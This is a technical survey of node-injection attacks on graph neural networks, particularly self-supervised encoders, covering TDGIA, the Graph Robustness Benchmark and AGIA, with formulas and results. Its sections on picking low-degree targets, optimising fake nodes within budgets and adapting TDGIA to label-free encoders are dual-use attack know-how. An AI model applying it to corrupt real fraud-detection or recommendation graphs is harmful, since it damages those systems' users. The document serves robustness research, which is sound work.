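# Node-injection attacks on graph neural networks trained without labels

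## How injected nodes reach a representation learned without labels

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In most graphs used in machine learning, each node also has a list of numbers, called its features. Cora, a citation network long used as a standard test, has 2,708 computer-science papers as nodes and 5,429 citations as edges. Each paper's features are 1,433 numbers that record its words. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that computes a node's representation by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists fraud detection, friend recommendation and the prediction of drug properties among the uses of these models.

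A node-injection attack, also called a graph injection attack, adds fabricated nodes to a graph without changing existing nodes or edges. The attacker chooses the new nodes' features and which existing nodes they link to. On a social network, this means opening fake accounts and connecting them to real ones. Graph modification attacks, which have been studied more, change existing edges or the features of existing nodes. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, regard modification as possible in theory but difficult in practice, because the attacker needs the authority to change the target nodes.

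Labels are scarce in this field. The usual split of Cora, for example, gives a model 140 labelled papers to learn from. This makes self-supervised encoders appealing. These are GNNs that learn to turn nodes or whole graphs into vectors (embeddings) using an objective built from the graph itself, without class labels. A small classifier can then be trained on the embeddings with only a few labels. An attacker who wants that classifier to fail has to change the embeddings. Injected nodes can do this because GNNs combine each node's features with those of its neighbours, however they were trained.

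### Neighbour aggregation

Dai and colleagues write one layer of a GNN in the general form

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, $h_v^{(0)}$ is its raw features and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The aggregation might be a sum or a mean. The combination usually involves learned weights and a nonlinear function. After $k$ layers a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ hops of it.

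*Deep Graph Infomax* (Veličković, Fedus and colleagues, 2018) used two common versions of this rule. For a large graph of Reddit posts, it built its encoder from plain averages over a node and its neighbours, so each neighbour of a node with $d$ neighbours gets weight $1/(d+1)$. For citation networks, it used the graph convolutional network (GCN), which gives the edge between nodes $u$ and $w$ the weight $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_w+1)}$. The GCN weight shrinks as a neighbour's own degree (its number of edges) grows, so a fabricated node linked to twenty targets influences each of them less than one linked to a single target. Under plain averaging, the fabricated node's degree does not affect its weight.

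Neither rule has a term for whether a neighbour is genuine. Whatever attaches to $v$ enters the sum.

### Four ways to train without labels

*Deep Graph Infomax* (DGI) trains an encoder to distinguish the true graph from a scrambled one. At every step the training procedure makes a corrupted copy of the graph: it keeps the edges and shuffles the features among the nodes, so that nodes end up in the wrong neighbourhoods. The encoder produces vectors $h_i$ for the true graph and $\tilde h_j$ for the corrupted one. The average of the true vectors, passed through a sigmoid function, gives a summary vector $s$ of the whole graph. A discriminator $D(h,s)=\sigma(h^\top W s)$, with a learned matrix $W$, then scores how likely a node's vector is to belong with that summary, and training maximises

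$$\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log D(h_i,s)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\big(1-D(\tilde h_j,s)\big)\right].$$

Deep Graph Infomax (DGI) also tests an encoder with random, untrained weights. On Cora, a linear classifier labeled 47.9% of the test papers correctly from raw features, 69.3% from the untrained encoder's embeddings, and 82.3% from DGI's. More than half of the improvement over raw features therefore came from aggregation, before any training. Training added even less on Reddit, where the untrained encoder scored 0.933 and DGI 0.940, against 0.585 for raw features. On these datasets, at least, an attacker who corrupts the aggregation is interfering with the step that produces most of the improvement.

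Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning*, compare nodes with other nodes instead of with a summary. Their method, GRACE, makes two views of the graph at every training step. A view is an altered copy of the graph, here one with random edges deleted and random feature dimensions set to zero. The encoder gives node $i$ the vector $u_i$ in one view and $v_i$ in the other. These two form a matching pair, and vectors of different nodes form non-matching pairs, or negatives. The standard loss for this comparison is InfoNCE:

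$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(u_i,v_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $s(\cdot,\cdot)$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors after a small projection network, $N$ is the number of nodes, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. If the encoder mapped every node to the same vector, the fraction would equal 1 and the loss 0. A node's loss falls below zero only when its own two vectors are more similar to each other than $u_i$ is, on average, to the other view's vectors. GRACE's actual loss also adds negative pairs from within a single view to the denominator, $\sum_{j\neq i}e^{s(u_i,u_j)/\tau}$. Zhu and colleagues found this worked better than plain InfoNCE on all four citation networks they tried, with 86.7% against 85.0% on Pubmed.

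DGI and GRACE produce contrastive encoders, which are self-supervised encoders trained to tell matching pairs of representations from non-matching ones. GRACE's views are limited because they only remove edges, whereas attacks on graphs often rely heavily on adding them, as Jovanović, Faber and colleagues noted in *Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021).

Comparing every node with every other node takes memory that grows with the square of the graph's size. Thakoor, Tallec and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Representation Learning on Graphs via Bootstrapping*, removed the need for negative examples. Their method, BGRL, uses an online encoder to process one view and a target encoder to process the other. A small predictor network then predicts each node's target vector from its online vector, and training maximises the cosine similarity between prediction and target. Gradients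 update only the predictor and the online encoder, whose parameters are $\theta$. The target encoder's parameters $\phi$ are a moving average of $\theta$, updated by $\phi\leftarrow m\phi+(1-m)\theta$. On a graph of 13,752 Amazon products, BGRL needed 0.58 GB of memory and GRACE needed 5.14 GB.

BGRL's loss permits a useless solution in which every node gets the same vector, but Thakoor and colleagues did not observe this collapse in practice. *Rethinking and Simplifying Bootstrapped Graph Latents* (2023) attributes this to the predictor, which decorrelates the vectors of different nodes as a side effect. That paper also classifies BGRL as contrastive learning, as many do. Under the stricter definition above, BGRL is self-supervised but not contrastive, and the distinction matters when an attack exploits the negatives.

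GraphMAE has no pairs at all. Hou, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *GraphMAE*, hide the features of a random subset of nodes, often about half, behind a learned placeholder vector, and train the model to reconstruct them. The encoder processes the masked graph. The procedure then overwrites the encoder's output for the same nodes with a second placeholder, so the decoder, a one-layer GNN, has to recover each hidden node's features from the vectors of its neighbours. For the set $\tilde V$ of masked nodes, with true features $x_i$ and reconstructions $z_i$, the loss is the scaled cosine error

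$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\tilde V|}\sum_{i\in\tilde V}\left(1-\frac{x_i^\top z_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|z_i\|}\right)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma\ge 1.$$

In GraphMAE's scaled cosine error, an exponent above 1 shrinks the contribution of nodes that the model already reconstructs well. On Cora, GraphMAE reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 79.7% without masking and 79.1% with ordinary squared error. *Discrepancy-Aware Graph Mask Auto-Encoder* (2025) still uses a similar masked autoencoder as its backbone, with the same error function.

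*Rethinking Graph Masked Autoencoders through Alignment and Uniformity* (2024) describes GraphMAE's task as recovering a node's features from its surroundings, out to as many hops as the encoder and decoder have layers combined. Reliance on neighbours is therefore part of the training objective. Experiments are needed to show whether this makes the trained encoder easier to attack.

Researchers usually test the encoder with a linear probe, whichever objective trained it. They freeze the encoder, compute an embedding for every node, and fit a linear classifier to the embeddings of the labelled nodes, typically logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Because the encoder is frozen, the labels don't affect the embeddings. The probe's accuracy is called the downstream accuracy, and an attacker tries to lower it.

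Because the probe is linear, its failure condition is simple. Let the probe score class $c$ as $w_c^\top h+b_c$, and suppose it currently gives a node class $y$. If an attack moves the node's embedding from $h$ to $h+\delta$, the score of class $c$ overtakes that of class $y$ exactly when

$$(w_c-w_y)^\top\delta \;>\; (w_y-w_c)^\top h+b_y-b_c.$$

The right-hand side is the node's margin. The left-hand side depends on how far the embedding moves and in which direction.

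### The attack as a pair of block matrices

Write the clean graph as a feature matrix $X$, with one row per node, and an adjacency matrix $A$, whose entry is 1 where two nodes share an edge and 0 elsewhere. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, define the attacked graph as

$$X'=\begin{bmatrix}X\\X_{\mathrm{atk}}\end{bmatrix},\qquad A'=\begin{bmatrix}A&A_{\mathrm{atk}}\\A_{\mathrm{atk}}^\top&O_{\mathrm{atk}}\end{bmatrix}.$$

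$X_{\mathrm{atk}}$ holds the features of the injected nodes, $A_{\mathrm{atk}}$ their edges to original nodes, and $O_{\mathrm{atk}}$ the edges between injected nodes. The only formal difference from a modification attack is that injection leaves the blocks $X$ and $A$ unchanged instead of rewriting their entries.

The attacker can inject at most $\Delta$ nodes, each with between one and $b$ edges, and must keep every feature value within an allowed range. Chen and colleagues set this range from the smallest to the largest value in the clean feature matrix. For their version of Cora, Zheng and colleagues give a sample configuration that allows twenty injected nodes with twenty edges each and feature values between −0.9 and 0.9. The attacker can therefore add up to 400 edges to a graph that has a few thousand.

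Without the limit on features, a single injected node with enormous feature values could dominate any average it entered, making the attack trivial to carry out and almost as easy to spot.

### Two injected neighbours

In an invented graph, every original node has the feature vector $(1,0)$. The encoder is a single layer that averages a node with its neighbours, and the probe picks the class of the larger coordinate. On the clean graph every embedding is $(1,0)$, so every node gets class one. The budget allows injected nodes to have feature values from −1 to 1, which is more generous than the rule of Chen and colleagues, since the clean values here run only from 0 to 1.

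An attacker now attaches two injected nodes with features $(-1,1)$ to a node that has one original neighbour. Its new embedding is

$$\frac{(1,0)+(1,0)+(-1,1)+(-1,1)}{4}=(0,\ 0.5),$$

and the probe switches to class two. The same two injected nodes attached to a node with twenty original neighbours give

$$\frac{21\cdot(1,0)+2\cdot(-1,1)}{23}\approx(0.83,\ 0.09),$$

and the class stays put. In general, $k$ such nodes flip a target with $d$ original neighbours when $2k>d+1$, so the well-connected node would take eleven. This is why some attacks, TDGIA among them, favour targets with few edges.

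The range of feature values allowed matters about as much as the number of injected nodes. If the attacker had to keep feature values between 0 and 1, the best injected feature would be $(0,1)$ and the condition would become $k>d+1$. The attacker would then need three injected neighbours for the poorly connected node and twenty-two for the well-connected one.

The attacker needed only features and edges to move the embedding, because its calculation used no labels. Labels matter when the attacker chooses which direction to move it. Had the two injected nodes carried $(-1,-1)$, the poorly connected target would have landed at $(0,-0.5)$. That point is as far from $(1,0)$ as $(0,0.5)$ is, but the probe would still have picked class one. The node's margin is 1. The displacement $(-1,0.5)$ reduces this margin by 1.5, while $(-1,-0.5)$ reduces it by only 0.5. To tell the two displacements apart,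 an attacker needs some information about where the classes lie, whether from labels, the probe or a substitute for them.

A second averaging layer spreads the disturbance to the target's neighbour. Suppose that the target's one original neighbour has no other edges, and that the injected nodes link only to the target. After two layers the target is at $(0.25,0.375)$, still in the wrong class. Its neighbour has moved from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0.25)$, although no injected node links to it. The neighbour keeps its class, but its margin falls to a quarter of its original value.

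### What the attacker knows and aims at

Experiments on this subject differ in both the attack and how the victim model is trained. Chen and colleagues inject nodes, but they attack classifiers trained with labels. Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, attack contrastive encoders, but only by adding and removing edges between existing nodes. Applying a numerical result from one setting to the other requires justification, and the rest of the threat model can differ as well.

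A white-box attacker knows everything about the victim model, including its parameters and any defence. A black-box attacker does not know the model, but in the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues it still has the whole graph with its features and all labels except those of the test nodes. It can also send the victim a limited number of queries. Such an attacker typically trains a surrogate model in place of the victim, computes the attack on the surrogate, and relies on the attack also damaging the victim.

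An attack can also be targeted, meant to cause errors on a chosen set of nodes, or non-targeted, aimed at test nodes in general. The choice of nodes can affect the result. Jovanović and colleagues measured accuracy under a targeted attack on forty test nodes per dataset: the ten with the smallest margins on the surrogate, the ten with the largest, and twenty at random. Guerranti and colleagues attacked the predictions for all test nodes jointly, so percentages from the two designs are not comparable.

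The literature uses "adaptive" for two unrelated things. In the name of the injection attack AGIA, it describes how the attacker builds the new nodes, alternating between edges and features and choosing each based on the other. "Adaptive injection" fits this meaning. Guerranti and colleagues call an attack adaptive when the attacker optimises it against the model under test, which is better called a "model-adapted attack". An attack can be either without being the other. For example, AGIA run on a surrogate is adaptive injection but is not adapted to the victim. Model adaptation matters more for judging a claim of robustness, since an attack computed on another model may fail simply because it transfers badly. Guerranti and colleagues argue that evaluations based on random noise or transferred attacks can overestimate robustness for this reason.

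### Corrupted inputs and corrupted training

In an evasion attack, the attacker injects nodes at test time, after the model is trained. The encoder's and probe's weights stay fixed, so the attack does harm only by changing the inputs, as in the worked example. Guerranti and colleagues test contrastive encoders this way. They train the encoder, fit the probe on its frozen output, then attack with both fixed. The damage is local and reversible. With a $k$-layer encoder, the embeddings of nodes more than $k$ hops from any injected node stay essentially the same, and deleting the injected nodes restores the original embeddings.

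In a poisoning attack, the injected nodes are already in the graph when training starts, so the encoder learns from them. How they affect training depends on the objective. When DGI trains on all nodes of a single graph, it averages the injected nodes' vectors into the summary $s$ and shuffles their features onto original nodes in the corrupted copy. In GRACE, each injected node becomes an additional negative example for every original node. In GraphMAE, an injected node supplies context for reconstructing its neighbours, and whenever it is masked, its fabricated features become a training target. The resulting weights apply to every node, including those far from the attack, and deleting the injected nodes afterwards does not repair the weights, so the developer has to retrain the encoder.

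Poisoning is not always worse for the victim than evasion, though. The developer fits the probe after training the encoder, on embeddings that the poisoning has already shifted, so the labels can partly correct for a shift that affects the labelled and test nodes alike. They can't do this in an evasion attack, because the attacker injects the nodes after the probe has been fitted.

It also matters whether the test nodes are present during training, as they are in the transductive setting (without their labels), or are new to the model, as in the inductive setting. The KDD 2020 competition that introduced the injection scenario on a large academic graph was transductive. Zheng and colleagues point out that this is a flaw, because a defender who already has every genuine node can memorise them and treat any other node as injected. Their benchmark therefore trains models on trusted data and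 allows injection only at test time, when the genuine test nodes are also new to the model, so a defender can't assume that an unfamiliar node was injected.

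## TDGIA and the Graph Robustness Benchmark

The KDD 2020 competition drew hundreds of entries. Entrants could add up to 500 nodes to a citation network of more than 600,000, but the best entry lowered the score of the defended models by only 3.7 percentage points. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) more than doubled that drop with the same number of nodes. TDGIA is short for Topological Defective Graph Injection Attack, and the "topological defects" are weak spots in the graph's structure, mostly nodes with few edges. The attack is non-targeted, meaning that it aims to lower accuracy across all test nodes.

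Two earlier injection attacks, NIPA (Node Injection Poisoning Attack) and AFGSM (Approximate Fast Gradient Sign Method), are poisoning attacks, so experimenters have to retrain the victim model for each attack. NIPA uses reinforcement learning to build its nodes, which makes it too slow for large graphs. AFGSM adds nodes one at a time and uses a linear approximation of the model to compute harmful features quickly. Zou and colleagues point out that those studies attacked weak models such as a plain GCN. TDGIA follows the competition's rules and is a black-box evasion attack, so attacks can be compared on the same trained models.

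### Why using edges makes a model attackable

Zou and colleagues call a model "GIA-attackable" if adding nodes to some graph can change its prediction for a node that was already there. They prove that a model is GIA-attackable if its predictions don't depend on how the nodes are numbered and if changing only the edges of some graph can change its prediction for some node $i$.

The proof takes two such graphs, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and joins them at $i$, so that $i$ keeps its neighbours from both. An attacker can reach this combined graph by injecting nodes into either $G_1$ or $G_2$. If injection never changed a prediction, $i$ would have the same prediction in all three graphs, which contradicts the starting assumption.

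Almost every GNN has both properties. The proof doesn't depend on labels and still works if the model outputs an embedding instead of a class, so it also covers self-supervised encoders. However, the construction nearly doubles the size of the graph, so the proof shows that a harmful injection exists but not that one fits a realistic budget.

### Choosing which nodes to link to

To find cheap injections, Zou and colleagues look at how much one GNN layer's output changes when new neighbours appear. Suppose the layer sums its neighbours' features $h_u$ with weights $w_u$. For a target $v$ with original neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$ and injected neighbours $I(v)$, the sum changes by

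$$\Delta f=\sum_{u\in\mathcal{N}(v)}\Delta w_u\,h_u+\sum_{u\in I(v)}w_u\,h_u.$$

The original neighbours' features stay fixed, but their weights shift because $v$ now has more neighbours. The injected nodes add a term of their own. TDGIA chooses edges before it has chosen any features, so at this stage it can only look for targets on which an injected node would carry a large weight. Under both the GCN rule and plain averaging, that weight grows as the target's degree shrinks. The attacker doesn't know which rule the victim uses, so TDGIA mixes the two weights:

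$$\lambda_v=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{d\,\deg(v)}}+\frac{0.1}{\deg(v)},$$

where $d$ is the number of edges allowed per injected node. The attack then adjusts $\lambda_v$ for the surrogate's confidence:

$$\mu_v=\big(\alpha p_v+(1-\alpha)\big)\lambda_v,\qquad \alpha=0.33.$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the target's label. The attacker doesn't have the true labels of the test nodes, so it uses the surrogate's predictions as pseudo-labels. A higher $p_v$ raises the score, even though a node that the surrogate is unsure about should be easier to flip. This likely helps later in the attack, when nodes that have already flipped have a low $p_v$ and the attacker therefore adds new edges to other nodes.

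Degree matters much more than confidence in this score. With $d=100$, a node with two edges has $\lambda_v\approx0.114$ and a node with twenty has $\lambda_v\approx0.025$, a ratio of about 4.5. The confidence factor ranges from 0.67 to 1, so it can change a score by a factor of at most 1.5. It can rank a node with three edges, but not one with four, above a node with two. Because $\lambda_v$ always falls as degree rises, an attacker who ignored confidence could replace 0.9 and 0.1 with any positive numbers and get the same ranking.

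The derivation is a first-order approximation, and Zou and colleagues extend it from one layer to several by assuming that the changes in the weights are small. That assumption is poor for some of the nodes that TDGIA prefers. Under plain averaging, a single injected neighbour on a node with two edges takes a third of the total weight. The experiments therefore support the score more strongly than the derivation does.

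### Injecting in batches and optimising the features

TDGIA spends its budget in five batches, each with a fifth of the injected nodes. For each batch it does the following:

1. It runs the surrogate on the graph as attacked so far and computes $\mu_v$ for every test node.
2. It links the new nodes to the test nodes with the highest scores. With $b$ new nodes of $d$ edges each, this covers the top $b\times d$ targets.
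3. It optimises the new nodes' features by gradient descent for 2,000 steps, then adds the finished nodes to the graph.

A natural loss for the third step is $\ln p_v$, which the attacker would minimise. Its derivative is $1/p_v$, which grows without limit as $p_v$ approaches zero. The optimiser would then put most of its effort into nodes that it has already flipped. TDGIA instead gives each test node $v$ a smoothed loss and minimises the average over all of them:

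$$\ell_v=\begin{cases}(4+\ln p_v)^2 & \text{if } p_v>e^{-4},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Once $p_v$ falls below $e^{-4}$, or about 1.8%, a node contributes nothing and only the other nodes affect the optimisation. Above that point, the derivative is $2(4+\ln p_v)/p_v$, which never exceeds about 40.

The limits on feature values cause a similar problem. If the attack simply cut each value off at the edge of the allowed range, a value that had drifted outside would have a gradient of zero and stay stuck there. TDGIA can avoid this by passing an unrestricted number $x$ through a sine function,

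$$\frac{\max+\min}{2}+\frac{\max-\min}{2}\sin(x),$$

which always lands inside the range. Nothing in the loss makes an injected node resemble its neighbours, a weakness that later versions of the attack address.

### Results against defended models

Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA on the competition's citation network, on ogbn-arxiv (another citation network) and on the graph of Reddit posts. They injected 500 nodes into each graph, about 1% of the number of test nodes, with up to 100 edges per node. On the competition graph, they attacked the competition's twelve best defence submissions. On the other two, they attacked seven GNNs that had featured in top submissions, including RobustGCN, a model designed to resist attacks. The surrogate was a GCN with layer normalisation, which rescales each node's vector to a standard mean and spread.

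| Dataset | Nodes | Victims | No attack | AFGSM | TDGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD Cup 2020 | 659,574 | 12 competition defences | 68.57% | 64.74% | 60.49% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 7 GNNs | 71.34% | 66.96% | 58.53% |
| Reddit | 232,965 | 7 GNNs | 95.62% | 93.61% | 88.14% |

These figures are weighted averages that count the most accurate defences most heavily. The plain average over the twelve competition defences fell further, from 65.54% to 55.00%. Most of the top attacks cut an undefended GCN's accuracy on the competition graph much more, from 68.37% to below 35%.

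The comparison with the competition's own entries needs some care because TDGIA used information about the defences that a strict black-box attacker would not have. Many of the defences deleted nodes whose degree was close to 100, so Zou and colleagues limited injected nodes to 88 edges on this graph. AFGSM is a fairer comparison because it had the same limit, and TDGIA still did about twice as much damage (8.08 points against 3.83).

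Most of this advantage seems to come from the choice of edges. With 500 nodes of 88 edges each, the attacker has 44,000 edges to distribute among 50,000 test nodes. Most competitors spread their edges evenly, whereas TDGIA can link to the same weak nodes in successive batches. Its edge selection almost doubled the drop in weighted accuracy compared with even or random linking. The smoothed optimisation helped less. When Zou and colleagues added it to AFGSM, the drop grew from 3.83 to 4.09 points. When they added it to FGSM, a simpler gradient attack with random edges, the drop grew from 3.53 to 4.14.

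The choice of surrogate also made a large difference. TDGIA lowered the performance of the competition defences by 8.08 points with a GCN as the surrogate, but by only 4.87 with GraphSAGE, a GNN with a different aggregation rule. Zou and colleagues suggest that attacks computed on a GCN transfer well because most other GNNs are based on it.

### The benchmark's datasets and test sets

In the same year, Zheng and colleagues, a team that overlaps with TDGIA's, built the Graph Robustness Benchmark, with its black-box evasion attacks and unseen test nodes, to compare attacks and defences under common rules. It has five datasets:

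| Dataset | Type | Nodes | Edges | Injected nodes (easy, medium or hard set / full set) | Edges per injected node | Mean degree (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | citations | 2,680 | 5,148 | 20 / 60 | 20 | 1.53 / 2.96 / 5.23 |
| CiteSeer | citations | 3,191 | 4,172 | 30 / 90 | 20 | 1.01 / 1.74 / 3.82 |
| Flickr | images | 89,250 | 449,878 | 200 / 600 | 100 | 5.00 / 6.02 / 11.03 |
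| Reddit | posts | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 500 / 1,500 | 200 | 29.23 / 68.36 / 150.99 |
| Aminer | citations | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 500 / 1,500 | 100 | 1.99 / 5.12 / 13.25 |

Aminer is the KDD 2020 competition graph. Cora and CiteSeer are slightly smaller than their usual versions because Zheng and colleagues used a cleaned release without duplicate papers.

"Easy" and "hard" describe the attacker's task. To build the test sets, Zheng and colleagues rank all nodes by degree and set aside the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. They divide the rest into three equal groups by degree and draw a random sample from each, with each sample containing 10% of the graph's nodes. The low-degree sample is the easy set, and the high-degree sample is the hard set. The full set combines all three samples, and most of the remaining nodes serve as training data.

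On Reddit, the ten best defences average 89.56% accuracy on the easy set and 97.25% on the hard set when no nodes are injected. TDGIA lowers these averages to 81.62% and 97.04%, a drop of 7.9 points on the easy set and 0.2 on the hard set. About half of the 15-point gap between the two sets under attack is therefore present without the attack, because nodes in the easy set have fewer neighbours and are harder to classify.

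Much of that difference comes from the size of the edge budget relative to the number of neighbours each node has. The attacker can add 100,000 edges to a test set of about 23,300 nodes, or 4.3 edges per node. If it spread them evenly, injected nodes would make up about 13% of a typical neighbourhood in the easy set, but under 3% in the hard set. TDGIA spreads its edges unevenly, but even a concentrated attack has to outweigh about 150 genuine neighbours per node in the hard set.

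Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. The "ten best defences" on Reddit include two models with no defence, GraphSAGE and TAGCN. On the easy set, GraphSAGE's accuracy fell from 89.96% to 71.00%, while that of TAGCN with layer normalisation fell only from 92.11% to 90.59%. Adversarial training, in which the developer injects hostile nodes during training so that the model learns to tolerate them, had mixed results. On Aminer's easy set it almost fully protected GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GAT fell from 59.88% to 42.40% without adversarial training, and from 59.67% to 59.54% with it. But on Reddit's easy set, adversarially trained TAGCN fell from 93.05% to 70.17%, a larger drop than TAGCN had with no defence (90.99% to 78.83%). The hostile nodes used in training were generated with FGSM, and learning to tolerate them did not protect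 TAGCN against TDGIA.

TDGIA is not always the strongest attack. On Cora's easy set, it lowered the average accuracy of the ten best defences from 76.9% to 70.3%, while SPEIT, an attack by the team that won the KDD 2020 competition, lowered it to 66.0%. On Flickr's full set, TDGIA did about as much damage as injecting nodes with random edges and features. It lowered the average from 49.21% to 48.26%, and random injection lowered it to 48.32%. TDGIA is also slow. It took nearly two hours to attack Reddit's full set, while FGSM took about 19 minutes.

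### How much rankings depend on tuning and targets

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested how well published rankings hold under a stricter procedure. They ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six datasets. The attacks change edges around chosen nodes rather than inject new nodes, and the models attacked are supervised, so the results apply to TDGIA only by analogy.

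Many studies pick forty target nodes, some by margin and others at random, as Jovanović and colleagues did for contrastive encoders. This method takes no account of degree, so it can leave out the well-connected nodes that are hardest to attack. Ngo and colleagues used fifty targets, including the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. Attacks on the high-degree nodes succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even against undefended models. This agrees with the gap between the easy and hard sets in the injection benchmark, so two quite different kinds of attack support the claim that nodes with few edges are more vulnerable.

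Tuning the victim also changed the results. Developers normally choose settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate by checking accuracy on held-out data, but many attack studies use fixed settings. On Cora and CiteSeer, tuned victims were generally easier to attack. In one case, tuning shifted an attack's success rate by 15 points on average. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made the victim more robust. In the Graph Robustness Benchmark, Zheng and colleagues gave nearly all their models the same learning rate and dropout, so differences of a few points between defences could well change, or reverse, if each model were tuned separately.

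The type of graph mattered even more for the ranking of the attacks. Nettack, a well-known attack, had an average rank of 1.64 out of seven on graphs with high homophily, where connected nodes tend to share a label, and 5.48 on graphs with low homophily. Ngo and colleagues also included a deliberately naive attack that picks edges from node degrees and features, without gradients or a surrogate. On the homophilous graphs, it came last against undefended models but was the most damaging attack in 19 of 45 test-time settings against defended models.

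Rankings of defences were just as unstable. GNNGuard, which weakens or removes suspicious edges, was the best defence on homophilous graphs. On Chameleon, a graph with low homophily, it removed every edge, and no attack changed a single prediction. This robustness is useless because a model without edges gets nothing from the graph.

All five datasets in the Graph Robustness Benchmark come from citation networks or social media, and Ngo and colleagues criticise it for not separating graphs with high and low homophily. The benchmark's results support the broad finding about degree much better than they support any claim that one attack or defence is best overall.

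### Reusing TDGIA against a frozen encoder

All the models attacked in these three studies were trained end to end with labels. None was a frozen self-supervised encoder with a linear probe, so we can't assume the accuracy losses above would be the same for that setup, although parts of the attack can be applied to it.

Computing the degree score $\lambda_v$ requires only the graph and a guess at how the encoder weights a node's neighbours. The encoders in Deep Graph Infomax use the same two kinds of weighting that TDGIA combines. An attacker without labels could therefore rank the targets almost exactly as TDGIA does. It would have to drop the confidence factor, so it could no longer skip nodes that have already flipped, but the ranking would otherwise change only slightly. Injecting nodes in batches and using a sine function to keep features in range don't require labels either.

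The feature loss is different because it depends on $p_v$, a class probability. An attacker who has the training labels, as the benchmark allows, can get around this by training their own self-supervised encoder, fitting a probe to its output and using the probe's predictions as pseudo-labels. Gradients flow back through the probe and the encoder to the injected features, and the rest of TDGIA works unchanged.

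An attacker with no labels needs another objective. The attacker could group the embeddings into clusters and treat those as classes, or push each embedding as far as possible from its original position. But as the example with two injected neighbours showed, a large push in the wrong direction leaves the predicted class unchanged.

It is unclear how much this would weaken the attack. Random injection in the Graph Robustness Benchmark uses no labels, and it lowered the accuracy of the Reddit defences by only 1.2 points on the easy set, compared with 7.9 for TDGIA. However, it chooses both edges and features at random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to labels. An attack that used TDGIA's edges and label-free features would probably fall between the two.

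It is also unclear whether nodes optimised on a supervised surrogate would fool a self-supervised encoder. A GCN encoder trained by Deep Graph Infomax combines neighbours in the same way as a supervised GCN, which should help the attack transfer, but its weights come from a different objective. A mismatched surrogate can weaken the attack even when every model has learned from the same labels. When Zou and colleagues switched surrogates, the attack's effect fell from 8.08 to 4.87 points.

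## AGIA and injected nodes that resemble their neighbours

TDGIA optimises the features of its injected nodes without requiring them to resemble the features of the nodes they link to. Chen and colleagues showed that this makes such attacks easy to stop. They proposed a penalty on dissimilarity that any injection attack can add to its loss, and three new attacks designed to work with it: AGIA (Adaptive Graph Injection Attack), MetaGIA and ATDGIA.

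### Replacing an added edge with an injected node

Chen and colleagues claim that if the victim has no defence, injection can do at least as much harm as modification with the same budget. Their proof uses a linearised GNN, which is a GCN without the nonlinear functions between its layers. Its output after $k$ layers is $\hat A^kX\Theta$, where $\hat A$ holds the GCN edge weights and $\Theta$ the learned weights. The proof also assumes that both attackers find the best possible attack, that every node has at least one edge, and that the budget is small compared with the graph.

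The proof converts a modification attack into an injection attack, one change at a time. Suppose the modification attacker adds an edge between a target $u$ and a node $v$ from another class. The injection attacker instead creates a new node $w$ and links it to both $u$ and $v$. Let $d_u$ and $d_v$ be the degrees before the attack. In a one-layer model, the two attacks add these terms to the target's output:

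$$\text{added edge: }\frac{X_v}{\sqrt{(d_u+2)(d_v+2)}},\qquad \text{injected node: }\frac{X_w}{\sqrt{3(d_u+2)}}.$$

They are equal when $X_w=\sqrt{3/(d_v+2)}\,X_v$. Since $v$ already has at least one edge, the square root is at most 1, so the injected node is a scaled-down copy of $v$. Its features stay within the allowed range if that range includes zero. The injection attacker can then keep optimising $X_w$ to do more damage, while the modification attacker can't change the features of $v$.

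For deleted edges and altered features, the proof attaches a new node to $u$ alone. It covers deeper models by induction, but in those models the required features don't always fit within the allowed range. Suppose $u$ and $v$ each have one other neighbour, and $v$ and its neighbour already have the highest allowed value of some feature. To reproduce the added edge exactly in a two-layer model, the injected node $w$ would need a value about 11% above that maximum. The budget comparison also favours injection slightly, because a new node with two edges counts the same as a single added edge. Still, injection consistently did more damage than modification in the experiments without defences.

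### Why optimised features give the attack away

Before the extra optimisation, $w$ is exactly as similar to the target as $v$ was, because scaling a vector doesn't change its cosine similarity to another. The optimisation then pushes $X_w$ towards the wrong class. Chen and colleagues prove that under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small gradient steps and clips the result to the allowed range, the similarity between $w$ and $u$ never increases. The proof also makes the strong assumption that a node's features encode its class exactly.

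To measure the effect on a whole neighbourhood, they define the homophily of a node as

$$h_u=\mathrm{sim}\Big(X_u,\ \sum_{v\in\mathcal N(u)}\frac{X_v}{\sqrt{d_u\,d_v}}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is usually cosine similarity, $d_u$ and $d_v$ are degrees, and the sum weights the neighbours' features much as a GCN does. Homophily is often defined with labels, but an attacker doesn't have all of them, so this version uses only features. When Chen and colleagues plotted $h_u$ for all nodes, injection produced a cluster of values well outside the clean graph's distribution, while modification changed the distribution much less.

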